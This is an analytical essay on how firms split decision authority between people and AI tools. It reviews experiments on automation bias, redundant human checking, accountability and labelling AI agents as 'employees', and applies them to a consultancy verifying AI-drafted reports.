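Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. If a manager has the right to choose a heat pump project but knows nothing about heat pumps, she will usually do what an informed researcher recommends, so the researcher has the real authority. In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among several projects. Neither knows at first which project is which, but each can spend effort finding out. They prefer somewhat different projects, and some projects are so bad that neither would choose blindly. Giving the subordinate more real authority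 makes her more willing to investigate, but the superior loses some control over what the firm does.

Aghion and Tirole also list conditions, including overload and urgency, that increase a subordinate's real authority without a change in the organisation chart. An overloaded manager with 1,000 drafts to approve will accept the researcher's judgement on most of them. That may work well if the researcher has read the sources. If she hasn't, the tool's text goes out unexamined, even though the manager still has formal authority over it.

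*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adds an AI system to this model. The head of a firm must give the final decision to an employee or an AI. The employee's favourite option is worth somewhat less to the firm than the best one. She learns what the options are worth with a probability that depends on her effort. The AI learns this with probability *E*, at no cost, and then always picks the best option for the firm. If the employee decides, she takes her favourite option when she knows it and follows the AI's recommendation otherwise. If the AI decides, the firm follows her recommendation only when the AI hasn't learned what the options are worth.

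Under these assumptions the employee always works at least as hard when she decides as when the AI does, because her effort then gets her the option she prefers. If the AI decides, her effort is wasted whenever the AI finds an answer. In both cases she works less as the AI improves, because she can rely on it more.

The following figures use one of the paper's effort-cost formulas. The firm gets 100 from its best option and 80 from the employee's favourite. She gets half as much satisfaction from the firm's best option as from her own favourite. Her effort is the probability that she finds out what the options are worth.

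| AI finds the answer (*E*) | Her effort if she decides | Her effort if the AI decides | Firm's payoff if she decides | Firm's payoff if the AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 72.5 | 70.0 |
| 60% | 70% | 40% | 74.0 | 72.8 |
| 70% | 65% | 30% | 76.5 | 77.2 |
| 90% | 55% | 10% | 84.5 | 90.8 |

The firm should leave the decision with her at 60% and give it to the AI at 70%. More generally, the AI should decide if *E* is at least the share of the firm's best payoff that her favourite option delivers, which is 80% here. Below that level, the better choice depends on how much her effort drops when she loses the decision.

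Without AI, the employee in this example puts in full effort and the firm gets 80, more than in the first three rows. The firm gains from having an AI only if the AI finds the answer at least 75% of the time. This result depends on the effort formula and would disappear if the employee's effort hardly responded to the AI. Still, Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may rationally choose an AI worse than the best available. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports an experiment in which some recruiters did better with lower-quality AI.

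Athey and colleagues describe four kinds of AI that a firm might want. A *replacement* AI performs well enough to make the decisions, and the firm wants it to be as good as possible. An *augmentation* AI advises a person who keeps the decision and whose effort hardly drops as the AI improves. An *unreliable* AI makes the decisions, but the firm keeps it weaker than it could be so that people still make an effort. An *antagonistic* AI makes recommendations that the person with the final say dislikes. In Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI*, Athey explains that people are more motivated to pay attention if they are unhappy with what happens when they don't. Her example is hiring managers who prefer candidates like themselves. An AI trained on their past choices would copy that preference and keep them content.

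The consultancy could use a mild form of the unreliable AI, without introducing false claims, by setting its drafting tool to leave a blank wherever a figure needs a source. The researcher would then have to open the ministry's table to finish the sentence. This would take extra time for every figure, including those the tool would have got right.

The model is hard to apply to generative AI, mainly because the AI in its basic version makes no recommendation when it can't find the answer, so the employee can tell when she has to think for herself. The paper also considers a biased AI that sometimes recommends an inferior option, but all reports in the model are verifiable and nobody spends effort checking them. A language model writes a fluent paragraph whether or not its claim is true, and the researcher has to spend five minutes checking it. The case for letting the AI decide is therefore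 weaker for the heat-pump report than it appears in the table.

The table also treats *E* as known and fixed, but a firm learns how good its tool is by using it and may get a new version within months. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes that organisations continuously adjust an AI's authority as they gather evidence about its performance. This requires someone to keep checking a sample of the AI's decisions, including decisions the firm has already handed over to it.

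## Experiments on adding a second person to check

The arithmetic for the consultancy left open how much effort people put in when someone else is also checking and how often two people miss the same errors. Psychologists have measured both, mostly in experiments with students using simulated cockpits, control rooms and X-ray screens. When two people watch an automated system at the same time, the second usually adds little. Two people do better when they check one after the other, although the second may check less carefully if she can see what the first decided.

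### Two-person crews in a flight simulation

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment she published in 2000 with Kathleen Mosier and two other colleagues. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and 96 in two-person crews. Each crew completed four simulated flights. The students had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone.

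An automated aid announced these events and displayed what to press. It failed to announce six of them, which gave each crew six chances to make an omission error. It also displayed a wrong instruction six times, for example about a gauge that was not in the red zone, which gave each crew six chances to make a commission error. Skitka's team told everyone that the aid was reliable but not perfect and that the map and gauges were always right, so anyone who checked the map and gauges could have avoided all twelve errors.

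On average, crews made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors. Adding a second person made no significant difference to either number. With 48 crews in each group, a difference of more than about three-quarters of an error would have been significant. If two people had watched independently, each as carefully as one person alone, omission errors would have fallen by about 1.3. So the experiment is good evidence that two-person crews did worse than an independent pair would have, but it can't rule out a small benefit from the second person.

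Skitka also varied what the students were told beforehand. The group told that they could check the aid against the gauges averaged 3.84 commission errors. The group told that they must check it averaged 3.31, which was not significantly fewer. A third group was also told that they must check it, and learned what omission and commission errors are and how to prevent them. They averaged 2.59, significantly fewer than either other group. Half of all the crews saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction from the aid, but this made no significant difference. None of these measures reduced omission errors.

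The order to verify is like an R (for "responsible") in a RACI chart, since it only assigns a duty. At the consultancy, an hour spent studying the drafting tool's past mistakes might help the researcher more than a firmer job description. But even the best-trained students followed more than two of the six wrong instructions.

The second crew member had a weak version of the verifier's role. The co-pilot was supposed to help watch the instruments, but also had to solve 75 multiplication problems as a stand-in for navigation and radio work. Only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who spotted a wrong instruction had to speak up in time, and the pilot had to listen. The error counts don't show whether co-pilots failed to check the instruments or couldn't persuade the pilot. A parallel simulation at NASA also found automation bias among trained pilots in crews, but according to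 Skitka it had no comparable group of pilots flying alone.

Another experiment in Skitka's report suggests that a co-pilot might add so little because a student with an automated aid was, in a sense, already sharing the job. A co-pilot was one more party to leave it to. Eighty students flew alone, some with the aid and some without it. Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, and students without it missed 0.18. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

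### Sharing a control room

Skitka counted errors, so she couldn't tell how hard each person was looking. In Berlin, Domeinski and colleagues (2007) recorded the checking itself. They had people supervise an automated process alongside other tasks, and led some of them to believe that a crewmate was supervising it too. Those people checked the automation less often than people working alone. However, the study didn't compare a pair's combined checks with one person's, and people working alone already checked so much that a pair had little room to improve.

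In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. The participants ordered chemicals using mental arithmetic, exchanged coolant by opening and closing valves, and supervised a system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers. For each of 144 diagnoses, they could click on two readings to see whether the system was right. If they did nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared. Some participants worked alone, while the others believed that the person at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the pair's joint result counted.

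People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses, and people sharing the task checked 85. Pairs covered 125, counting every diagnosis that at least one partner checked. That was 13 more than people working alone. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.18), but with so few people, this doesn't show that there was no difference. Two people who each kept to the solo rate and skipped diagnoses independently would have covered about 137, so the drop in effort removed roughly half of the gain a second person could have added. Each sharer's rate, 59%, was just above the break-even rate of 53% from the earlier formula.

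The pairs' lead also shrank over the session, as people working alone checked slightly more and people sharing the task checked slightly less. After the first eight minutes, it had almost disappeared. The automated system made no mistakes in this experiment, so the figures don't show how many errors anyone would have caught.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek added real failures. People who shared the task and expected only a team result found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and two of them together found no more than one person working alone. Another group shared the task but expected feedback on their individual performance afterwards. They checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, and two of them together found more than one person working alone. Since the feedback was due only after the experiment, the difference came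 from expecting it rather than learning from it.

### Checking after someone else

In most offices, the second person checks after the first. The second person might get a clean copy of the report or one with the first person's ticks in the margin. Experimenters call checking the clean copy a *blinded* check and checking the marked copy a *nonblinded* one.

The experiment closest to the consultancy's work is in Conte and Jacobs (1997), *Redundant systems influences on performance*, where people looked for errors in a document. According to Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, people who followed a highly reliable first reader spent less time on the document and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable reader did not. Bertović (2016), whose work Cymek also describes, told some inspectors of copper parts that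 a highly experienced colleague had checked the parts first. They found as many flaws as inspectors who were told nothing about the colleague's experience. The colleague had found only 66% of the flaws, and seeing those misses seems to have affected the inspectors more than being told about the colleague's experience.

Cymek and Manzey (2022) compared blinded and nonblinded checks in another chemical-plant simulation, where people had two other tasks at the same time. Neither person checked less when the second checker couldn't see the first verdict. But second checkers who saw the verdicts of a partner who was nearly always right checked much less and missed more of the defects that the partner had missed. They didn't put the saved effort into the task they didn't share. Pairs still found more defects than people working alone in both experiments.

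Cymek repeated the comparison in 2024 without the extra tasks. About 60 people in each of two experiments searched 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for a letter E hidden among Fs. They moved a small window over each image to sharpen it, and a coloured frame warned them if they took too long. A tenth of the images contained an E. The table counts an E as found by a pair if either person found it.

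| Measure | Alone | First checker | Second checker | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found out of 9, blinded | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| Targets found out of 9, nonblinded | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
| Seconds per image, nonblinded | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |
| False alarms in 320 images, nonblinded | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

(The blinded figures are averages over the four quarters of the session. The nonblinded targets are from the last quarter only.)

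In the blinded experiment, pairs found 71% of the targets and people working alone found 40%. If the two partners' misses had been unrelated, pairs would have found 73%, so the correlation between their misses (*ρ* in the models) was close to zero. Pairs used twice the inspection time and raised nearly twice as many false alarms.

In the nonblinded experiment, first checkers knew that someone would see their marks. They spent more time per image than people working alone, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. Second checkers spent significantly less time than first checkers, but not significantly less than people working alone. In the last quarter, these pairs found 67% of the targets, compared with 70% for blinded pairs.

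The nonblinded pairs were artificial, which weakens the apparent finding that it hardly matters whether the second checker sees the first verdict. Second checkers saw marks that Cymek had scripted, and she later combined their results with those of first checkers whose marks they had never seen. The scripted partner marked every target for the first three-quarters of the session and none of the nine targets in the last quarter. The script also contained no false marks, so second checkers could neither remove one nor be misled by one.

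Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, made a machine appear to do the first check. Forty-two students looked for scratches, cracked capacitors and soldering faults in images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while the others received boards that a robot arm called Panda had supposedly inspected, with red marks around the defects. Panda's inspection was staged, and the researchers supplied the marks. These covered every defect for the first three-quarters of the session but left out 5 of 24 in the last quarter.

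People working after the robot found 3.30 of those five on average, and people working alone found 4.23 of them. The *p*-value that Cymek and colleagues give, 0.029, fits a one-sided test. On a two-sided test, the difference would narrowly miss the usual significance threshold, so the experiment needs repeating with more people.

Both groups spent about the same time on each board, uncovered nearly all of it and rated their effort as high. Cymek and colleagues suspect that people working after the robot kept moving the mouse but took in less of what they uncovered. If so, a manager can't detect the problem from a log of hours worked or documents opened. For example, a manager can see from a log that the researcher opened the ministry's table, but not whether she compared the right row with the draft.

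The robot still helped. It correctly marked 91 of the 96 defects and people added another 3.3, which brings the total to 98% if nobody removed a correct mark. People working alone found about 80%.

### Lower effort and anchoring

A second checker may also *anchor* on the earlier verdict, starting from it and not moving far enough when the evidence supports a different one. Anchoring and loafing call for different changes to the role.

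Partners in the 2016 control-room experiment couldn't see each other's results, so lower effort has to be the explanation, and hiding verdicts would have changed nothing. The 2018 result suggests that individual feedback is the better remedy. At the consultancy, this means recording which figures each person checked and telling them afterwards what they missed. Planted errors would make this easier.

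The remedy for anchoring is to withhold the first checker's verdict until the second checker has recorded her own. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024) similarly distinguishes between independent hospital double checks and those "primed" by a colleague's information. Withholding the verdict can also keep the second checker from making less effort, because a colleague who sees sixty ticks in the researcher's handwriting may reasonably conclude that there is little left to find.

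But first checkers seemed to try harder when they knew a colleague would see their work. A firm might get both benefits if the colleague checks a clean copy, records his verdict, and only then compares it with the researcher's. The Berlin experiments didn't include that arrangement.

It is also unclear why hiding the verdict was enough to keep up effort in the sequential experiments but not in the control room. Cymek points to research showing that people loaf less on difficult tasks, where they feel their own contribution counts. One diligent person could have verified every diagnosis in the control room, but people searching alone for the letter E found fewer than half.

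Researchers have tried the same remedy with AI advice by asking people to decide before they see it, with mixed results. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) cites earlier studies in which people who had already decided followed wrong advice less often. In its own experiment, people who decided first and then saw the AI's suggestion with a contrasting alternative relied on wrong advice about as often as people who got an ordinary explanation. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that combining separate human and AI judgements (independent aggregation) improves accuracy.

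Separate judgements are easy to arrange for a yes-or-no question but much harder for a twenty-page draft, because the verifier has to read the draft to know what to check, and by then she has seen the tool's answer. The consultancy could partly solve this by turning claims into questions. If someone asks the researcher how much heat pump installations grew last year, without mentioning the 14%, she has to get the number from the ministry's table.

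### From gauges to AI-written text

The drop in effort probably carries over to professionals, at least for routine work such as comparing sixty figures with their sources. Having other tasks seems to make the drop larger. Second checkers' effort clearly fell in the 2022 experiment, when they had two other tasks, and fell much less in the 2024 experiment, when they had none. The experiments also differed in other ways, but researchers at a consultancy nearly always have other work waiting, so in this respect they are closer to the 2022 checkers.

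The experiments were also short, and the participants knew that researchers were studying them. Robohub's *Do humans get lazier when robots help with tasks* quotes the Berlin team's view that people lose much more motivation in long, routine shifts with little feedback. Concern for their professional reputation could instead keep people motivated, but the students who looked for the letter E had no such reputation at stake.

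The near-zero correlation between partners' misses is less likely to carry over. A letter hidden in visual noise is hard to see, but nobody has a prior belief about where it is. Colleagues at one firm may share outdated beliefs and so miss the same errors, which means a second reader from the same office will probably add less than Cymek's pairs suggest.

The robot's contribution carries over only partly, because Panda found defects that already existed, whereas a drafting tool adds its own errors to the report. The circuit-board experiment is a closer match if the consultancy buys a second AI system that highlights doubtful claims in the draft. Of the defects the robot missed, people working after it found 22% fewer than people working alone. With the same proportional drop, the researcher would catch about 62% of the errors in claims without a highlight, down from 80%. The firm would still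 catch more errors overall if the highlights exposed enough of the others.

Polished text misleads people who check it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy, and experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who use AI agents described how they oversee them. One asked an agent to write code, tried a few functions and moved on without reading the code. People were more careful when the stakes were high, so their lighter checks were partly deliberate. But one admitted of busy periods, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly."

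A citation can make physicians much more likely to accept a language model's advice, even when the advice is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered medical questions first on their own and then with a model's advice. When the physician had been right and the model was wrong, physicians kept their own answer 92% of the time if the advice had no citation and 35% of the time if it had one. Citations also made them more willing to accept correct advice, and overall, helpful changes to their answers outnumbered harmful ones by nearly five to one.

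These physicians worked alone, but their results can be used to roughly estimate what a second reader could add. If two physicians each rejected 35% of wrong advice that included a citation, and their errors were independent, both would still accept 42% of it. The real figure would probably be higher, because both would see the same persuasive citation.

Single reviewers sometimes catch most of an AI's mistakes. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found this in a legal task, checking whether a case meets the requirements for a ruling against a defendant who hasn't responded. Reviewers followed some of the AI's wrong recommendations, but its correct ones helped them more than the wrong ones hurt. If one reviewer already catches most of the errors, a second has fewer left to find and less reason to make an effort.

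A direct test would give the same AI-written text to single readers and to pairs, some of them blinded, and count the errors each group found. Such experiments are hard to find, even in 2026. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) offers related evidence on effort. Pairs held discussions with a generative AI agent through three interfaces, then rated how far they had left the work to it. The person with the stronger preferences in each pair reported leaving less of the work to the agent with an interface called Roundtable than with either of the other two, while the other person reported no difference. These are self-ratings and may not show how well people check, since the circuit-board inspectors rated their effort as high while they missed defects.

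*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) offers more direct evidence on accuracy. Teams of people answered quiz questions with two AI systems and could change their answer after seeing the systems' answers. When both AIs gave the same correct answer, teams that had been wrong switched to it 82% of the time, compared with 68% on average. When the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct one in more than 10% of cases. When one AI gave the same wrong answer as the team and the other gave the correct one, the team rejected the correct answer 64.5% of the time. The teams that were best at answering questions were not the best at using the AIs.

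These figures don't isolate the effect of each extra person, but they suggest that groups treat agreement as evidence, even when it comes from two systems that could share the same mistake. If the consultancy has a second model check its draft and shows the researcher that the model agrees, she sees two matching verdicts before she has opened the ministry's table.

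## Experiments on holding the checker accountable

In the Berlin control room, people who shared a task checked as much as people working alone if they expected feedback on their individual results. Other researchers went further and told people they would have to justify their work. The effect on errors seems to depend on what people have to justify and whether they take the demand seriously.

The partner at the consultancy faces the same choice. She could hold the researcher accountable for meeting the deadline, getting the figures right, satisfying the client, or opening the ministry's table.

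### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

Skitka and Mosier, who ran the experiment on two-person crews, also tested accountability with Mark Burdick in a study published in 2000. Some students expected to justify their overall performance on a simulated flying task, and others expected to justify the accuracy of their decisions. Both groups showed less automation bias than students who had nothing to justify. Making students answerable for other parts of the task did not have this benefit.

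This makes sense if accountability mostly redirects attention. A researcher who has to explain every late report will prioritize meeting the deadline, and the easiest way is to open fewer sources.

The results from professional pilots are less encouraging. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots. Telling the pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance. But pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to verify it and made fewer errors.

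The second finding is only a correlation, because the experimenters could randomly assign which pilots were held accountable but not which ones felt accountable. A conscientious pilot may both feel accountable and check the instruments, without the feeling causing the checking. Or the checking may come first, because a pilot who has verified everything finds it easy to say afterwards that she felt accountable.

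One possible reason the instruction worked with students but not with pilots is that airline pilots already answer to an employer and a regulator, so an experimenter's questions add little. Students in a psychology laboratory normally answer to nobody. If that is right, an instruction will do more for a junior analyst than for a chartered engineer, though the experiments didn't test this.

When explaining their decisions, the pilots also tended to "remember" cues that had never appeared. That is a problem for any firm that relies on asking people afterwards what they checked. If the manager asks the researcher whether she saw the 14% in the ministry's table, she may sincerely say yes even if she didn't. It would be safer to ask her to save the row when she finds it.

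### Six experiments on unchecked AI output

Le and Kunz, in *When humans stop thinking* (2026), tested monitoring accountability on generative AI in six experiments with 1,370 participants. They define *AI complacency* as an employee's tendency to deliberately leave AI output unchecked, even when it contains errors.

In the first experiment, people played employees of a marketing agency who had to approve four AI-written social media posts for a clothes shop. They had read the shop's opening hours and delivery terms. Two posts were correct. The third said the shop was open around the clock, and the fourth offered free shipping on every order instead of only on orders over $50.

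The experiment varied accountability partly through its instructions. Under the strict version, people were responsible for thoroughly verifying all the AI's content and submitting it to a manager, and they had to justify their decisions before anything went to the client. Under the light version, they only had to do basic verification, and the posts could go out without the manager's review. The other five experiments used similar instructions with different tasks.

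| Task | Error in the AI's version | People | Felt accountability, strict / light | Rise in complacency per point less accountability | Effect of one more point of complacency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media posts | Wrong opening hours; free shipping for all | 200 | 6.07 / 5.63 | 0.30 | Odds of accepting the wrong posts × 1.75 and × 1.60 |
| Summary of customer feedback | Praise for colours that no customer mentioned | 160 | 6.03 / 4.87 | 0.20 | Odds of accepting × 1.70 |
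| Car dealer's sales email | Online-only offer extended to the showroom | 239 | 6.32 / 3.56 | 0.29 | Odds of accepting × 1.40 |
| Refund request | Missing charger left out | 279 | 5.63 / 4.75 | 0.16 | Willingness to check down 0.14 |
| Clinic appointments | Doctor's break left out | 250 | 6.04 / 3.66 | 0.14 | Willingness to check down 0.11 |
| Warranty letter | Fault blamed on the customer's power supply | 241 | 5.96 / 5.14 | 0.31 | Error score up 0.20, not significant |

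(The numbers of people are those in the regressions. The error score in the last row measures a tendency to trust AI output that is factually wrong.)

In all six experiments, people who felt less accountable for checking were more complacent. In the first three, more complacent people were also more likely to accept the wrong output. The second experiment recruited retail workers. Neither their experience nor their self-rated readiness to use AI had a significant effect on complacency, but the odds of accepting the wrong summary roughly doubled with each additional point of readiness.

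Le and Kunz describe this as a causal test of accountability, but their main analysis has the same weakness as the pilot finding. They assigned the instructions at random, then used people's ratings of how accountable they felt to predict complacency. Those ratings also differ between people who read identical instructions. In the social media experiment, the instructions changed the average rating by less than half a point and, by a rough calculation from the published figures, explained only about 4% of the variation in felt accountability. Most of the remaining variation would have existed without the instructions, so conscientiousness could explain much of the link between felt accountability and complacency.

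The car-dealer experiment is better evidence that instructions matter, because instructions account for nearly half of the variation there, compared with about 40% in the clinic experiment.

The effect on errors looks modest even if feeling accountable does make people check. In the car-dealer experiment, the light instructions lowered felt accountability by 2.76 points compared with the strict ones. At the estimated rates, this would raise complacency by 0.8 points and the odds of accepting the wrong email by about 31%. If half of the people under strict instructions accepted the email, about 57% would accept it under light ones. The same calculation for the wrong opening hours gives a rise from 50% to 52%.

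These figures cover only the effect of felt accountability that passes through complacency. Felt accountability may also affect decisions in other ways, and in two experiments the estimates for those other effects ran in the opposite direction. In the retail experiment, each one-point decrease in felt accountability raised the odds of accepting the wrong summary by about 12% through complacency and lowered them by about 8% in other ways. The 8% figure could easily be due to chance, but together the two estimates give little sign that people who felt less accountable let more errors through. A direct comparison of acceptance rates under strict and light instructions would be a better test than the regressions.

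The strict instructions also combined three things that a firm can assign separately: a duty to verify thoroughly, a manager who would look at the work, and an obligation to justify decisions. The consultancy would want to know which of these helped, because adding a sentence to a job description takes almost no effort and a manager's review takes hours. Most of the experiments also don't show whether accountable people reject too much. Except in the social media task, every document contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have looked like an excellent verifier.

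### Busy people and shared work

Le and Kunz used the refund experiment to test whether complexity and workload change the effect of low accountability. Some people read a detailed five-step refund procedure and others a simplified one. Some had several urgent tasks waiting, while others had only a few requests and no pressing deadlines.

Lower felt accountability went with significantly more complacency only when the procedure was complex and people were busy. In that condition, complacency was 0.37 higher for each point less of felt accountability. The increase was 0.14 with a simple procedure and a light workload, which narrowly missed significance, and 0.12 and almost zero in the two mixed conditions. Such differences are hard to measure with 279 people split into eight groups, and the test for the combined effect only just reached significance.

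Still, the result fits the flight and chemical-plant simulations, where people had other tasks and relied on whatever was checking for them. At the consultancy, the researcher is probably most tempted to skip the ministry's table in a week when three reports are due. If the manager can ask about only a few checks, it would be good to ask about some from that week.

The clinic experiment varied *interdependence*, the extent to which colleagues rely on each other's work. When people believed that their scheduling depended on a team, their willingness to oversee the AI's output was 0.21 lower for each additional point of complacency. When they believed that they worked alone, complacency was not significantly related to willingness. Le and Kunz suggest that people in a team expect somebody else to look after quality.

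That resembles social loafing, but the evidence is weaker than in the control-room experiments, which recorded how often people checked, while this study measured how willing they said they were to check. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of teamwork, because people in the team version learned that an error could disrupt everyone's work, while those working alone learned that it would hardly matter.

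### Answering for the outcome or for the process

In the warranty experiment, a customer's television had a power fault. The diagnostic report suggested a defect inside the set, which the warranty might cover, but the AI's letter attributed the fault to the customer's home power supply. Le and Kunz told half of the participants that the company would judge them on the result, including customer satisfaction and the company's interests. The others expected the company to judge them on whether they followed its review procedure, whatever the result.

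Among people judged on procedure, the inclination to trust the wrong letter rose by 0.43 for each point of complacency, but complacency made no significant difference among people judged on the result. Le and Kunz conclude that accountability for outcomes protects against complacency, because following the steps can give people the illusion that they have been careful.

This seems to contradict the best-known review of accountability research. In 1999, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock argued that people think most self-critically when they expect to explain how they reached a judgement, rather than answer for a result. People should know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain it, and the audience should be well informed, want accuracy, and have a legitimate reason to ask. It also helps if people don't know the audience's views, since otherwise they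 can tell it what it wants to hear.

The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because "process" means different things in the two cases. Lerner and Tetlock meant that people must explain their reasoning, whereas the warranty participants had to comply with a procedure. At the consultancy, a manager who asks "How do you know it was 14%?" is asking the researcher to explain the reasoning. Filling in a column headed "facts checked" is compliance with a procedure, and the researcher can do it without knowing the answer to the manager's question.

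Le and Kunz's strict instructions required people to justify their checks, which is itself a form of accountability for process. So it would be odd to read the paper as an argument for judging people only on results.

The advantage of outcome accountability is also less clear than the conclusion suggests. It weakened the link between complacency and trust in the wrong letter, but this does not mean that it made people trust the letter less. At an average level of complacency, the two groups did not differ significantly, and the estimate was slightly worse for people judged on the result. Outcome accountability may have helped complacent people but made careful ones do worse. Perhaps the phrase "company interests" had this effect, since refusing a warranty claim saves the company money.

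Outcomes are also a poor guide to what the researcher did. With a reliable tool, her figures may be right even if she skipped checks. A figure she checked properly may also turn out wrong if the ministry later revises its table. Paying for correct results has a related problem, the rising cost of motivation that Wharton describes. The partner should still answer to the client for the result, but the researcher's account to the manager would be more useful if it covered what she opened, compared and left unresolved.

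### An "employee" called ALEX-3

Some companies now give AI agents names, job titles and a place on the organisation chart. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 23% worked for organisations that listed AI agents on an organisation or workflow chart, and 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate.

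Wiles's group then tested whether the label changes how managers check. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents, either job descriptions or budgets, that contained deliberate errors. The group told about a third of the managers that they had produced the drafts themselves with an AI tool. It told others that the drafter was an employee who reported to them, either an AI named ALEX-3 or a human named Alex. The documents were the same under each label.

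Across the 813 managers analyzed, the AI-employee label had no significant effect on how well they checked, whether they asked for further review when they could lose something by asking, or how much responsibility they took themselves. Managers given the AI-tool label found 41% of the errors, and the estimate for the AI-employee label was less than one percentage point lower. About a quarter of the AI-tool group later misidentified who had written the drafts, which may have made the comparison slightly less clear.

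The figures that have attracted attention come from managers whose organisations already listed AI agents on a chart. The table gives the results for that group.

| Measure | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors found | 37% | 30% |
| Combined accuracy score | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for further review, with a possible penalty | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility assigned to oneself | 51% | 42% |
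| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

(The right-hand column adds the estimated effect to the average in the left-hand one. The accuracy score combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged items that really were errors.)

The widely quoted 44% rise in requests for review is the increase from 50% to 72%. The 9-point fall in personal responsibility also matches. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary of the team's article in *Harvard Business Review*, also reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors. The March 2026 draft of the full paper reports a 16% fall in the combined accuracy score and, by its own estimates, a fall of about 19% in the share of errors found. The 18% is presumably a slightly different calculation of the 19% figure. BCG's summary doesn't mention that all its figures apply to a subgroup.

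The omission matters because, if the same 23% of managers in the experiment worked for organisations with AI agents on their charts, the subgroup had about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each label. The difference between this subgroup and everyone else in how far responsibility shifted is only marginally significant, although the difference in requests for review is much clearer. The abstract of the trial's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists error detection and escalation among the outcomes but doesn't mention the division by organisation chart.

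Employers with AI agents on their organisation charts also tend to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI, and these differences were not randomised. Wiles and colleagues split the sample by firms' size, whether they were in the technology industry, and managers' daily use of AI, and none of these splits reproduced the pattern. This makes the organisation chart a more plausible explanation, but some other feature of those firms could still account for the pattern.

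Wiles and colleagues suggest that the label matters when managers find it credible. A manager who has never seen an AI agent on an org chart may take "ALEX-3, your direct report" as a figure of speech. Where such agents are normal, she may treat the draft as a subordinate's work and feel less responsible for it. But the AI can't take over the responsibility she gives up, because nobody can discipline it or withhold its bonus. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, recounts a manager's description of an organisation where people respond to errors by asking why an agent called Kevin made a mistake. Bovens's account of accountability raises the further question of who can demand an explanation from the agent.

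The same subgroup did not respond this way to the human Alex. If anything, managers in those organisations found more errors and asked for less further review with the human label than with the tool label, though neither estimate is precise. So a firm can't assume that managers will supervise an "AI employee" as they would a junior colleague.

### Asking for another review

Wiles and colleagues asked about further review in two ways. When it cost nothing, about 97% of managers with the AI-tool label wanted it. They then offered managers three tickets for requesting review if they had found fewer than half of the errors, and took three away if they had found more. Requests fell to 46%. (The tickets stood in for the cost of using another person's time.)

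An escalation point that anyone can use for free will therefore receive almost everything, including many drafts that don't justify the engineer's limited hours.

In the subgroup, the AI-employee label made managers find fewer errors themselves and pass more of the work to somebody else. In *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), BCG's Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, calls this "passing the buck". The experiment doesn't show that managers checked less because they planned to ask for help, since it asked about further review only after the 20 minutes were over. They may well have done so, because an extra reviewer gives a manager a reason to relax.

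Asking for help instead of signing was often the right decision, too, because most managers had found fewer than half of the errors and the ticket rule rewarded them for admitting it. In the subgroup, the AI-employee label raised by about 17 percentage points the share of managers whose choice matched their actual performance.

Suppose a second reader finds 37% of the remaining errors in the documents they receive, and managers ask for help equally often whether they checked well or badly. With the tool label, managers find 37 of every 100 errors and send half of the documents to the second reader, who finds another 12. With the AI-employee label, managers find 30 and send on 72% of the documents, and the second reader finds another 19. Both arrangements catch 49 errors, but the AI-employee label requires 44% more second reviews.

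The second reader may also do worse than this if he assumes that the manager has already removed the obvious errors, as second checkers did in some of the Berlin experiments. A firm can make that assumption less likely by requiring the manager to state what she checked and what she couldn't resolve before she passes a document on.

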